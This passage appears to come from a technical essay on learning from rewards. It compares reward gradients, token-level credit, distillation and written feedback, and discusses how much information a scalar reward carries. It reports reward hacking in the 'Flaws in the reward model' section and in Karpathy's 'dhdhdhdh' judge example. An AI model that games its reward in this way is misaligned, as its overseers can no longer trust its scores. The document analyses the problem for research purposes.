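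At the higher temperature, however, the reward model receives a blend of four tokens, which is unlike any text in its training data. At the lower temperature, the blend is almost a real token, but the derivative is close to zero on most draws and very large on the few where two options nearly tie. A *straight-through* estimator scores a real token with the reward model, then calculates the derivative as if the input had been the blend, so the score is exact but the derivative is approximate.

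These methods can need careful tuning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) combines them to train the hidden reasoning steps of a language model that plays chess. At a temperature of 1, the model's first choice was drawn nearly every time, which left almost no variation to learn from. At a temperature of 8, random noise across a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens made the output incoherent. The final version used a temperature of 4 and limited the choice to the 20 most likely tokens.

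*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) applies a differentiable reward to speech synthesis. Its method, DiffRO, trains a language model that turns text into speech tokens. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes the reward as the log-probability that a speech recogniser, given the sampled tokens, assigns to the original text. This resembles the distal teacher, since the system has the correct text but not the correct speech tokens. The speech system *CosyVoice 3* (2025) uses DiffRO in place of the usual reinforcement learning loop, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

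### Using the gradient to share out a reward

A reward model's gradient can also improve a policy gradient method without replacing it. GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, including tokens that made the response worse. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2026) keeps GRPO's direction at each token but uses the reward model's gradient to set the size of each token's update.

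At position t, a straight-through estimator gives gₜ, the derivative of the reward model's score with respect to the logits. GRPO makes the sampled token aₜ more likely by moving the logits along kₜ = onehot(aₜ) − pₜ. The method, called DATC, multiplies the matching entries of gₜ and kₜ and adds the products to get a number dₜ. If dₜ is positive, making the token more likely should raise the score. The new weight for the token is

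A × T × softmaxₜ(A dₜ/τ)

where A is the response's GRPO weight, T is the number of tokens, and τ controls how unevenly the method spreads the weight. The average over the response is still A.

Suppose the reward model's derivative at some position implies that option 2 would score one point more than each of the other three. With probabilities of (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), gₜ is then (−0.10, 0.16, −0.04, −0.02), ignoring a scaling factor. This is the average REINFORCE update from the earlier example, which took hundreds of draws to estimate accurately. The derivative gives it after one draw, but its accuracy depends on how well the slope at one token predicts the scores of the others. dₜ is 0.188 if the model drew option 2 and −0.072 if it drew option 1. Option 2 would therefore get more of the credit than option 1 in a successful response and less of the blame in an unsuccessful one.

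Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO using the same reward models and the same number of sampled responses. The table gives the percentage of cases in which AlpacaEval, an automatic judge, preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| | GRPO | DATC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 |
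| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 |

DATC increased total GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%. The gain on the instruction-tuned Qwen model is smaller than the variation between DATC's three runs, but the other gains are larger than that variation.

Further tests on the base Qwen model show that the direction of the gradient matters. When the weights depended only on the lengths of gₜ and kₜ, and not on whether they pointed the same way, the win rate fell to 1.5%, below the model's 7.0% before reinforcement learning. Randomly reassigning DATC's weights among the tokens of each response gave 32.6%, so uneven weights alone do not help. Access to a reward gradient is not enough either, since P2T, an earlier method that uses it to estimate the effect of replacing each token, reached 36.4%, slightly less than GRPO.

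### Flaws in the reward model

A reward model's gradient shows how to raise the model's score, but raising it may not produce something people would rate highly. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' first version of AlignProp, the diffusion model began producing the same image for every prompt within two passes through the data. Clark and colleagues' images improved at first but eventually became nearly identical, a problem they call reward hacking.

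In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that exact gradients make the problem worse, because they amplify any flaw in the reward model and quickly lead the learner to exploit it. When they used DiffRO to make synthetic Mandarin speech more emotional, the speech model learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward model's score but sounded unnatural. Their method, RRPO, keeps DiffRO's gradient but retrains the reward model to be harder to exploit, using less confident labels, mixtures of different recordings, and small changes to its internal features chosen to cause errors. Twenty native speakers rated 50 test sentences on a scale from 1 to 5.

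| | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| RRPO | 3.78 | 3.81 |

DiffRO's loss of naturalness is small, and the 95% confidence interval for its rating, 3.48 to 3.74, includes the average ratings of the original and supervised models. RRPO used the same kind of gradient with an improved reward model and produced better speech, which suggests that the fault lay in the reward model. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy gradient method on the flawed reward model, so the experiment can't show that differentiating the reward does more damage than sampling. A policy gradient also moves towards whatever the reward model overrates, though perhaps more slowly.

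Munro's networks had a mild form of this problem in 1987, when LOWNET settled on responses whose predicted reward was higher than the maximum possible. Any method that maximises a prediction tends to find the places where the prediction is too high.

### Long processes

Even a perfect reward can have a useless derivative if a long process separates it from the learner's outputs. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains this using the chain rule. In a simulated robot, each moment depends on the one before, so the derivative of the final reward contains a product with one factor for every step. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.1, 400 steps multiply it by about 36 million billion, while if each step multiplies it by 0.9, almost nothing is left. Real simulations multiply by matrices instead of single numbers, but the product can grow or shrink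 in the same way. When small differences in the starting position lead to completely different movements, the system is *chaotic* and the derivative explodes.

The explosion is not a calculation error. Metz and colleagues illustrate it with a wide, shallow bowl covered in tiny ripples:

loss = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

The ripples move the loss up or down by at most 0.1, however large w is. But if w is 1,000, their slope can be as steep as 32, while the slope of the bowl at x = 5 is only 0.1. The derivative at any one point is correct, but it comes mostly from the ripples and gives almost no information about which direction leads to the bottom. A perturbation method compares values of the loss at nearby points, so the steepness of the ripples does not affect it. It estimates the slope of the loss averaged over the neighbourhood, and averaging largely cancels out the ripples.

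Metz and colleagues then tried to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk by backpropagating its reward through 400 steps. This failed completely, despite an extensive search for good settings, and limiting the size of the gradient did not help. Cutting the backward pass into shorter segments worked only within a narrow range of lengths. With very short segments, the robot learned only to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet, and with long ones, it learned nothing useful. Proximal Policy Optimization, which does not differentiate the simulator, easily beat every version that did.

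Denoising can also be a long process, and when Clark and colleagues backpropagated through more of its 50 steps, the gradients grew. They got their best results by differentiating only the last step. Prabhudesai and colleagues agree that always using all 50 is harmful, but they got a human preference score of 2.91 with only the last step, 3.14 with the last ten, and 3.30 when they chose a random number of steps each time. The two groups used different training settings, and nobody has established a number of steps that works best in general.

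### Jumps

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, describe how differentiating the reward can fail even in a one-step problem. Suppose a learner chooses a number θ, the environment adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0, the learner succeeds half the time, and the probability of success rises at a rate of about 0.4 as θ increases. But the reward is flat on both sides of zero, so its derivative is zero for every sample, and averaging more samples doesn't help. Because every sample gives the same value, the estimate also looks completely reliable.

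A perturbation method gets the right answer by multiplying each reward by the noise that produced it and averaging the products. The successes come from positive noise, and the average is 0.4.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the derivative correct on average but may not help in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000, and about four samples in 10,000 land on it. The average derivative is 0.4, the correct value. But in a batch of 100 samples, there is a 96% chance that none lands on the ramp, and then every derivative in the batch is again zero. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*.

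Physical contact creates such jumps and ramps, as when a ball just clears a wall or just hits it. Suh and colleagues modelled one block pushing another through a spring. The derivative worked better than sampling when the spring was soft, and worse when it was 100 times stiffer. In a simulated tennis game, a controller trained with derivatives missed many balls, while one trained by sampling learned to return them. Suh and colleagues also combined the two estimates, relying on the derivative where the reward was smooth and on sampling near the jumps. The combination was slightly faster than sampling alone.

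Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed that the derivative fails near jumps, but they doubt that jumps are the main difficulty in ordinary robot tasks. On three standard simulated robots, two of them with much stiffer contacts than usual, they gave more weight to the estimate that varied less across samples. For example, if the sampling estimate has a variance of 9, the derivative has a variance of 1, and their errors are independent, the derivative gets 90% of the weight and the combined variance is 0.9. The rule doesn't test for jumps, but versions that applied it separately at each time step did at least as well as the more complicated alternatives.

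The results for single estimates varied by robot. Sampling was worse than the derivative at balancing a pole on a cart, but better at making a one-legged robot hop. For the four-legged robot, both methods did poorly on their own, and mixing them worked much better. A derivative therefore gives a learner additional information, but the quality of that information depends on the task, and the learner may still benefit from sampling.

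### Target and derivative as separate properties

All of these cases, and the supervised ones, fit into a two-by-two table. The rows show whether the learner knows the target, and the columns show whether the score has a usable derivative.

| | Usable derivative | No usable derivative |
|---|---|---|
| **Target known** | Cross-entropy loss on a labelled character | A loss of 0 for the right character and 1 for any other |
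| **Target unknown** | A neural network's score for the beauty of an image | A customer's rating of a chatbot's reply |

Every entry is a single number. Whether the learner can use its derivative depends on both the formula and the process that leads to the score. For example, the beauty score would move to the right-hand column if the learner could affect it only through a chaotic simulation, or if the network's owner reported only the scores.

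A missing derivative is much easier to replace when the learner has the target. The learner can then swap the 0/1 loss for cross-entropy, which still leads to the right answer. Without a target, it has to build a substitute from the rewards it has received, as Munro did with HIGHNET, and that substitute may not be highest where the true reward is.

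## Feedback that says more than one score

An evaluator whose judgement has no derivative can still give the learner more than one number per response. It can score each step or token separately, or explain the error in words. It can also supply a full target, either a demonstration of a good response or a teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each position. The training objective is a single number in all these cases, but only some of these kinds of feedback show what the learner should have done instead.

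### Scores and targets for each token

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a language model answers "It's Sydney." in three tokens: "It's", "Sydney" and the full stop. For the second token, the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.2, "Melbourne" 0.2 and "Perth" 0.1, the same numbers as in the four-option example.

A score of −1 for the whole response makes all three tokens less likely, although two were fine. Scores of 0, −1 and 0 for the individual tokens make only the second one less likely. The table shows how each kind of feedback changes the logits at the second token.

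| Feedback | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for the whole response | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0, −1 and 0 for the three tokens | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A teacher's probabilities: 0.04, 0.90, 0.04, 0.02 | −0.46 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| A demonstration: "It's Canberra." | −0.50 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The first two rows are identical. The separate scores show where the mistake is, but not what should replace "Sydney", so "Canberra" and "Melbourne" rise by the same amount. The teacher's probabilities identify "Canberra" as the better choice. In that row, the update for each option is the teacher's probability minus the model's, just as the supervised update is the target minus the model's probability.

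A real token-level score behaves the same way. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to predict, at every token, the score the finished response would get. The change in the prediction from one token to the next is that token's score. When a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the prediction dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers turned out right. The drop shows where the error is but doesn't indicate that the number should have been 8.

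Nikulkov's models learned these token scores only from comparisons of which of two complete responses was better. Given just the first half of each response, the largest model picked the better one 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. Scores inferred this way are less reliable than those learned from people's or models' judgements of individual steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 and a model trained on step labels scored 78.3, though the second model was also nine times larger.

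### When denser scores pay for themselves

GRPO gives every step in an answer the same weight, so it penalises correct steps in wrong answers and rewards incorrect steps in right ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, had a language model check each reasoning step in another, GRPO-trained model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, without seeing whether the final answer was right. In the wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were correct, and in the right answers, 6.6% of the steps contained errors. The misplaced rewards and penalties tend to cancel out over many responses, so a developer has to decide whether finer scores would cost less than more responses.

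In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each token's credit into the average for its response (the whole-response part) and the token's difference from that average (the within-response part). If a two-token response has credits of 3 and 1, the whole-response part is 2 for both tokens, and the within-response part is 1 for the first token and −1 for the second. A single score for the response can produce only the whole-response part.

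The second part matters most when good and bad steps offset each other. If the chance of a right answer is 0.4 at the start, 0.9 after the first token and 0.4 again after the second, the credits are 0.5 and −0.5. Using their average, zero, as a single score would change nothing, while the separate credits make the first token more likely and the second less likely. The two parts can overlap when they are turned into parameter changes, because different tokens may push the same parameters in similar directions. Even so, Singh and colleagues found that most of the within-response update could not be produced by any reweighting of whole responses.

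To estimate the chance of success partway through a response, they cut each response at five points and had the model write four new endings from each cut. If three of the four endings reach the right answer from one cut and only one does from the next, the segment between the cuts gets a credit of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. They also tried a method that needs less compute, in which a small critic predicts the chance of success from the model's hidden state.

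With the same number of updates, the version with four endings was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GRPO on held-out mathematics problems. But the endings took up 91% of the tokens the model generated. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the version with four endings made only 50. The table gives the difference in accuracy from GRPO, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

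| Source of the token credits | Same number of tokens | Same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four endings per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two endings per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One ending per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit for the change in its prediction | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, final reward minus its prediction | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The denser scores were therefore worth using only if they took little or no extra computation. The same right-or-wrong check marks both the extra endings and complete new responses, so the experiment compares two uses of that check, and checking new responses was the better use. Choosing better prompts also helped more than the denser scores did. Training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time gained 0.8 points over GRPO at equal tokens and 0.5 points at equal training time.

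The study covers 1,668 runs, and Singh and colleagues fixed their main comparisons in advance. But the models in these equal-budget tests had at most 4 billion parameters, the problems all had numerical answers, and they adapted published methods instead of reproducing them exactly. One of those methods, VinePPO, uses nine endings at every reasoning step. Its developers reported that it beat GRPO and reached Proximal Policy Optimization's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

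### A stronger model as the teacher

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher assesses them, so the feedback covers the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version. The teacher reads the student's response and calculates the probability q that it would have given each token. If the student gave the token a probability of p, its score is

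ln q − ln p

With the probabilities in the table above, "Sydney" scores ln 0.04 − ln 0.5 = −2.53, and "Canberra" would have scored 1.50.

The teacher has a probability for every option, but this version uses only the one for the token the student sampled. The student gets one score per token, so after it samples "Sydney", it again raises "Canberra" and "Melbourne" equally. It finds out that "Canberra" is better only by sampling it. Over many draws, the average update at this token is (−0.54, 0.59, −0.03, −0.02). A student with all four of the teacher's probabilities could calculate that average immediately. Both students minimise the same scalar, the *reverse KL divergence*,

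Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

which is 1.44 here and would be 0 if the student matched the teacher. (The update in the table is different because it minimises cross-entropy.)

In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the other probabilities help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student either on the teacher's score for the sampled token or on the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens. The student averaged 28.2% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 36.4% after training with the scores, and 41.7% after training with the probabilities. Much of the gap arose because the two models divided some special markers into tokens differently, so the teacher gave low scores to text it would otherwise have scored higher. When Fu and colleagues excluded those markers, the averages were 40.7% with the scores and 41.5% with the probabilities. The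 scores alone thus gave most of the benefit, which makes sense because they produce nearly the same update on average as the probabilities.

Either form of distillation can take far less computation than learning from right-or-wrong rewards. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen3 team's results on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. A small model that started at 55.0% reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, but 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model from 60% to 70%. It estimates that supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses would have taken 9 times as much computation if the responses already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them. The fine-tuning estimates are extrapolations, and none of these figures includes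 training the teacher.

Pure on-policy distillation differs from reinforcement learning in its objective as well as its feedback. Shen and colleagues point out that it replaces expected reward with closeness to the teacher. It also requires a better model to act as the teacher, so it can't be used to improve the best model available.

A high score from the teacher means it would probably have written the same token next, which is not always a sign of quality. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalised the tokens where the reasoning went wrong but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier text. Those penalties were sensibly placed, but Fu and colleagues show a case where a student repeated the same text in a loop and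 the teacher kept giving the repeated tokens high probabilities.

Each token's score also leaves out the token's effect on later scores. Fu and colleagues explain that developers accept the resulting bias because the omission reduces noise. If a response becomes ten times longer, the worst-case bound on the variance grows by a factor of 100 when each token gets only its own score, and by a factor of 10,000 when each token gets the total for the response.

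### A model as its own teacher

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, which happened in 59% of the training steps Yu and colleagues examined. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, describe a method that can learn from a single response, right or wrong, without a stronger teacher. It has two phases:

1. The model answers problems, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. The model then reads its own answer, followed by a sentence stating that the answer is wrong and it will start over, or that it will rephrase a correct one. It writes a revision. Developers keep 6,000 examples in which the revision is correct and fine-tune the model on them.
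2. A frozen copy of this model becomes the *reviser*. The model answers a new problem, and the reviser sees the answer and whether it was right. At each position in the original answer, the reviser calculates probabilities for the next token, and the model trains to match them.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks. The methods used the same questions and a matched number of generated responses.

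| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| First phase only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

Most of the gain came from the first phase, supervised fine-tuning on successful revisions. The reviser's token-by-token feedback added 2.7 and 1.2 points and roughly halved answer length. He and colleagues note that GRPO might have benefited from more passes through the data.

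The second phase turns one right-or-wrong signal into a set of probabilities for every token, without any more information from the checker. If the four-option model learns only that "Sydney" is wrong, it can rule out "Sydney" and rescale the rest, which gives "Canberra" 0.4, "Melbourne" 0.4 and "Perth" 0.2. A reviser that gives "Canberra" 0.9 must be using other information too, such as facts about Australia that the model learned earlier but failed to use in its first answer.

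Experiments by He and colleagues support this explanation. Before the first phase, Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by only 1.1 points when it was told whether its answer was right and then revised it. After the first phase, revising raised accuracy by 5.0 points. When they skipped the first phase and used the untrained model as its own reviser, the second phase barely helped. The outside signal was equally informative with either reviser, but the untrained one could make little use of it.

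The feedback was also more specific when the answer was wrong. The reviser disagreed strongly with a few tokens in wrong answers, while its disagreements with right answers were spread more evenly. Training improved the model's revisions as well as its first answers, so He and colleagues replaced the frozen reviser with the newly trained model and continued training. This added at least three points on one set of mathematics problems. A model can evidently keep learning from its own revisions for a while, although a reviser that lacks the necessary knowledge cannot point to the right answer.

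### Feedback in words

Written feedback can narrow down the right answer without stating it. A comment that Sydney is Australia's largest city but not its capital would help a model that has learned some geography but confuses the largest city with the capital. If the model has learned nothing about Australia, the comment adds little beyond marking "Sydney" as wrong.

Words have no derivative, and a policy gradient cannot multiply an update by a sentence. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, therefore let the model read the feedback and then reassess its own answer. For each option at each token, their method, SDPO, calculates

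ln p(option, with the feedback) − ln p(option, without it)

and makes the option more likely if the result is positive.

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes code that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model processes its code again after this comment, the probabilities it assigns to the code fall mainly at the part that makes it include n. The comment doesn't mention that part, so the model has to infer the connection.

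Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model received error messages and failed tests as feedback, such as a report that line 73 had divided by zero and the input that caused the error. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, which used only numerical rewards. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many responses.

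The error messages probably do not account for the whole difference. When one of the model's other attempts at a problem succeeded, SDPO showed the model that solution instead of the error messages. On science and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, SDPO used only such solutions and still beat GRPO, by 70.2% to 66.6%. The programming result therefore reflects both the error messages and a different way of learning.

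Comments on a model's answer can be better feedback than a complete solution. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) compares step-by-step comments with a reference solution. The self-teacher penalised the wrong steps and reinforced the correct ones when it was given the comments. When it was given the reference solution instead, it penalised almost every token, even in correct steps, because the reference was worded differently. The reference contained the right answer, but it was harder to use for assigning credit to the model's own steps.

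### Token feedback that points the wrong way

Some token-level signals don't reliably indicate whether a token should become more or less likely. Yu and colleagues use the change in the model's confidence, measured as the logarithm of a token's current probability minus the logarithm of its probability under an earlier version of the model. If the probability of the wrong answer "Sydney" has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, the signal is 0.51. Using that as a reward would make "Sydney" even more likely. EP-GRPO avoids this by reversing the sign of the signal when the response scores below the group average.

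The correction is crude because it applies to the whole response. In a wrong answer, it penalises even correct tokens if the model has become more confident in them, and rewards any token in which the model has become less confident. The corrected signal still seems useful. Adding it to GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on five mathematics benchmarks from 18.1% to 20.0%, and the full method reached 22.9%, although Yu and colleagues used only one random seed.

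Self-distillation can also go wrong. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) reports an experiment on competition mathematics in which the teacher's average token signal was −0.050 for wrong responses and −0.033 for correct ones. A negative average is expected, because when a student samples tokens from its own probabilities, the average of ln q − ln p is negative unless the teacher's probabilities are identical. Subtracting a baseline corrects for this, but even then the signal did not reliably rank correct responses above wrong ones.

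*AVSD* (2026) examines the 20 tokens with the strongest signal in each wrong response. An ordinary self-teacher gave 12.3% of them positive credit, and a method that combines several self-teachers reduced this to 2.9%. The test counts all positive credit in a wrong response as a mistake, but some of it may have been deserved, since Yu and colleagues found that about half the steps in wrong answers were correct.

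The errors can also be systematic. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) finds that self-distillation favours tokens associated with shortcuts and discourages those associated with deliberation. This may be because a teacher that has already seen the solution needs less reasoning. The paper proposes reversing the direction of the update. In a related result, He and colleagues report that an earlier self-distillation method made a model that writes long chains of reasoning worse at competition mathematics. They suggest that a false start in such reasoning is often useful exploration, which token-level feedback may treat as an error.

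Feedback that points in the right direction can still do harm if it is weighted too heavily. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues gave their token credits a large weight, and the model ended 12.4 points below GRPO after the same number of updates. Throughout training, the part of the update that only token-level credit could produce stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. Yet the model's choices became much more random, and its accuracy fell from 25% to 12% between checkpoints. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model may have over-optimised the estimated chance of success at the expense of getting the answer right.

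## Arguments that a single number teaches too little

Some well-known arguments about reinforcement learning, evolution or the brain are based on how little a single number can teach. One way to test them is to keep the objective scalar and change only whether the learner has the target or the derivative. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument depends on the learner's feedback rather than on the objective being scalar.

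### The cake and the straw

In 2016 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI, compared intelligence to a cake. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), the bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

*A Path to AI*, the slides for a later talk by LeCun (2017), compares how much information different kinds of learning provide. A reinforcement learner predicts an occasional scalar reward, which provides a few bits for some samples. A supervised learner predicts a category or a few numbers, which provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. An unsupervised learner predicts one part of its input from another, such as the next frames of a video, and gets millions of bits per sample, though LeCun warns that these bits are unreliable. He argues that the more a machine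 has to predict, the larger it can usefully be. The slides quote Geoffrey Hinton's version of this argument, which is that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain needs about 10⁵ constraints per second, and only the senses supply that many.

Self-supervised, supervised and reinforcement learning can all use a scalar training objective. A video predictor might minimise the squared error averaged over every pixel of the next frame, which is a single number, like the score in a game. The predictor learns more from each sample because it also receives the frame. If a program hid the frames and reported only the average error, the predictor would have the same objective but would get about as much information as a reinforcement learner gets from a reward.

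LeCun's description of the reward also combines what it contains with how often it arrives. A game that gave a reward after every move would supply more bits than one that gave a reward only at the end, though each reward would still be one number. He added that the comparison was not a criticism of reinforcement learning, which his own laboratory used.

In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that learning from a final outcome is like "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and three attempts reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three more likely, including the tokens in mistaken steps. A person would instead review the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

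Karpathy calls the result noise. Williams proved that the noise averages out over enough attempts, but if the feedback identified which tokens had helped, the learner would need fewer attempts and could still maximise the same expected reward. Clark and colleagues' image model learned faster in a similar way, by using the derivative of the score without changing the score itself.

Karpathy told Patel that developers don't score every step because nobody has a reliable automatic way to give partial credit, and a language model acting as the judge is easy to fool. In one training run, the reward suddenly became perfect when the model being trained began writing nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can add that string to the judge's training data, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy still thinks reinforcement learning is better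 than the imitation that came before it, partly because a model can discover solutions that no person would have shown it.

### Counting bits

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes the argument quantitative. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the addition is the product of one column and one row. Thinking Machines argues that the information from supervised learning grows with the number of tokens in an episode (one attempt at a task), while a policy gradient method gets a roughly constant amount per episode because one reward covers all the tokens.

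In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which supplied 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 addition to the model's weights has about 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to store that information. As expected, on two sets of mathematics problems, training only a rank-1 addition worked as well as training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank additions did worse than full training once the amount of data exceeded what they could store.

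The figure of 320,000 bits is a sound upper limit for right-or-wrong rewards. Anyone with the original model, the problems and the random seeds could replay the run from the rewards, as Bob could replay Alice's training from the labels. The rewards would take 40 kilobytes, the same as the record of a MeZO run. MeZO minimised a supervised loss, so the small size of the record cannot be due to reinforcement learning's objective.

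The success of rank 1 is weaker evidence about how much the model learned. A small addition might also be enough because the model could already do most of the task.

A reward of 1 or 0 provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the chance of success is p, the average information is

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The table compares this with the information in a label to which the model gave probability p.

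| Chance of a correct answer | Right-or-wrong score, average | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 bits | 16.6 bits |

A single number can carry more than one bit of information. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that a 32-bit score for partial success could in theory supply 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. The limit of one bit per episode therefore applies to a pass/fail reward given once per episode, not to scalars in general.

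Ord estimates how much information per token each kind of training gives a large language model. Late in pretraining, each token of text provides about 3 bits. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before receiving a right-or-wrong signal gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take an AI agent a million tokens, the figure is below a millionth of a bit. Ord warns that these are upper limits and that a model may learn much less. Much of the information in pretraining is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

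### Why reinforcement learning works anyway

The simplest reply is that developers run many episodes. Thinking Machines calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes. Each update used 512 episodes, so much of the noise in individual rewards averaged out.

Developers can also train a critic, whose prediction of the reward still to come is its *value function*. The learner then reacts to the *reward prediction error*:

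reward now + value now − previous value

If a chess opponent blunders and the learner's estimate of its position rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the temporal-difference error is 0.5, and the learner can assign credit before the game ends. Like a coach's rating of each move, this error gives earlier feedback but doesn't show which move to play. The value function was trained on earlier rewards, so it adds no outside information about the current game.

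Value functions have helped less with language models. Beren Millidge reports in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that they do worse than methods like GRPO. Critics also gave no consistent advantage in Singh and colleagues' equal-budget comparisons.

The pretrained model probably matters most. A model that has never seen mathematics starts near the bottom of the table above, where a right-or-wrong score gives almost no information. Pretraining can bring it close to the top, where each attempt provides more than 5,000 times as much. Millidge makes the same point about "mid-training", in which developers train a model on examples that resemble the task until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Earlier systems that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen.

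Millidge says reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates. With 512 attempts per update, those ten updates provide at most 5,120 bits. He argues this is enough because the bits are all about the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining are about predicting words that don't affect success. His explanation is plausible for pretraining, though he calls the essay speculative.

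He also applies the explanation to fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, which he says works less well than a policy gradient even though the loss covers every token. The explanation is doubtful here because the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information is which answers were correct, as in reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE also makes the same update as supervised learning after each success. If the policy gradient does better, the more likely reasons are that it also learns from failures and that its answers come from the current version of the model.

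Ord suggests that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what a model learns more than its skill at any one task. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually, so an improvement on one test used to suggest improvements elsewhere. Reinforcement learning covers the tasks that developers select, and Ord expects fewer unplanned abilities from it. This hypothesis concerns the variety of the training tasks as well as the number of bits. A scalar objective doesn't prevent breadth, since pretraining has one too.

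### Evolution without a gradient

AI risk researchers often treat human evolution as a precedent because it is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. A common objection is that natural selection used only a score, roughly the number of descendants an organism left, while gradient descent uses a derivative for every parameter.

In one thought experiment from these debates, a network contains two copies of the same module, and a later part of the network ruins the output whenever the copies differ. A random mutation almost never changes both copies in the same way, so selection should leave them as they are, whereas gradient descent can change both at once.

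A small version has one number in each copy, a and b, and this loss:

L = ((a + b)/2 − 1)² + 10,000(a − b)²

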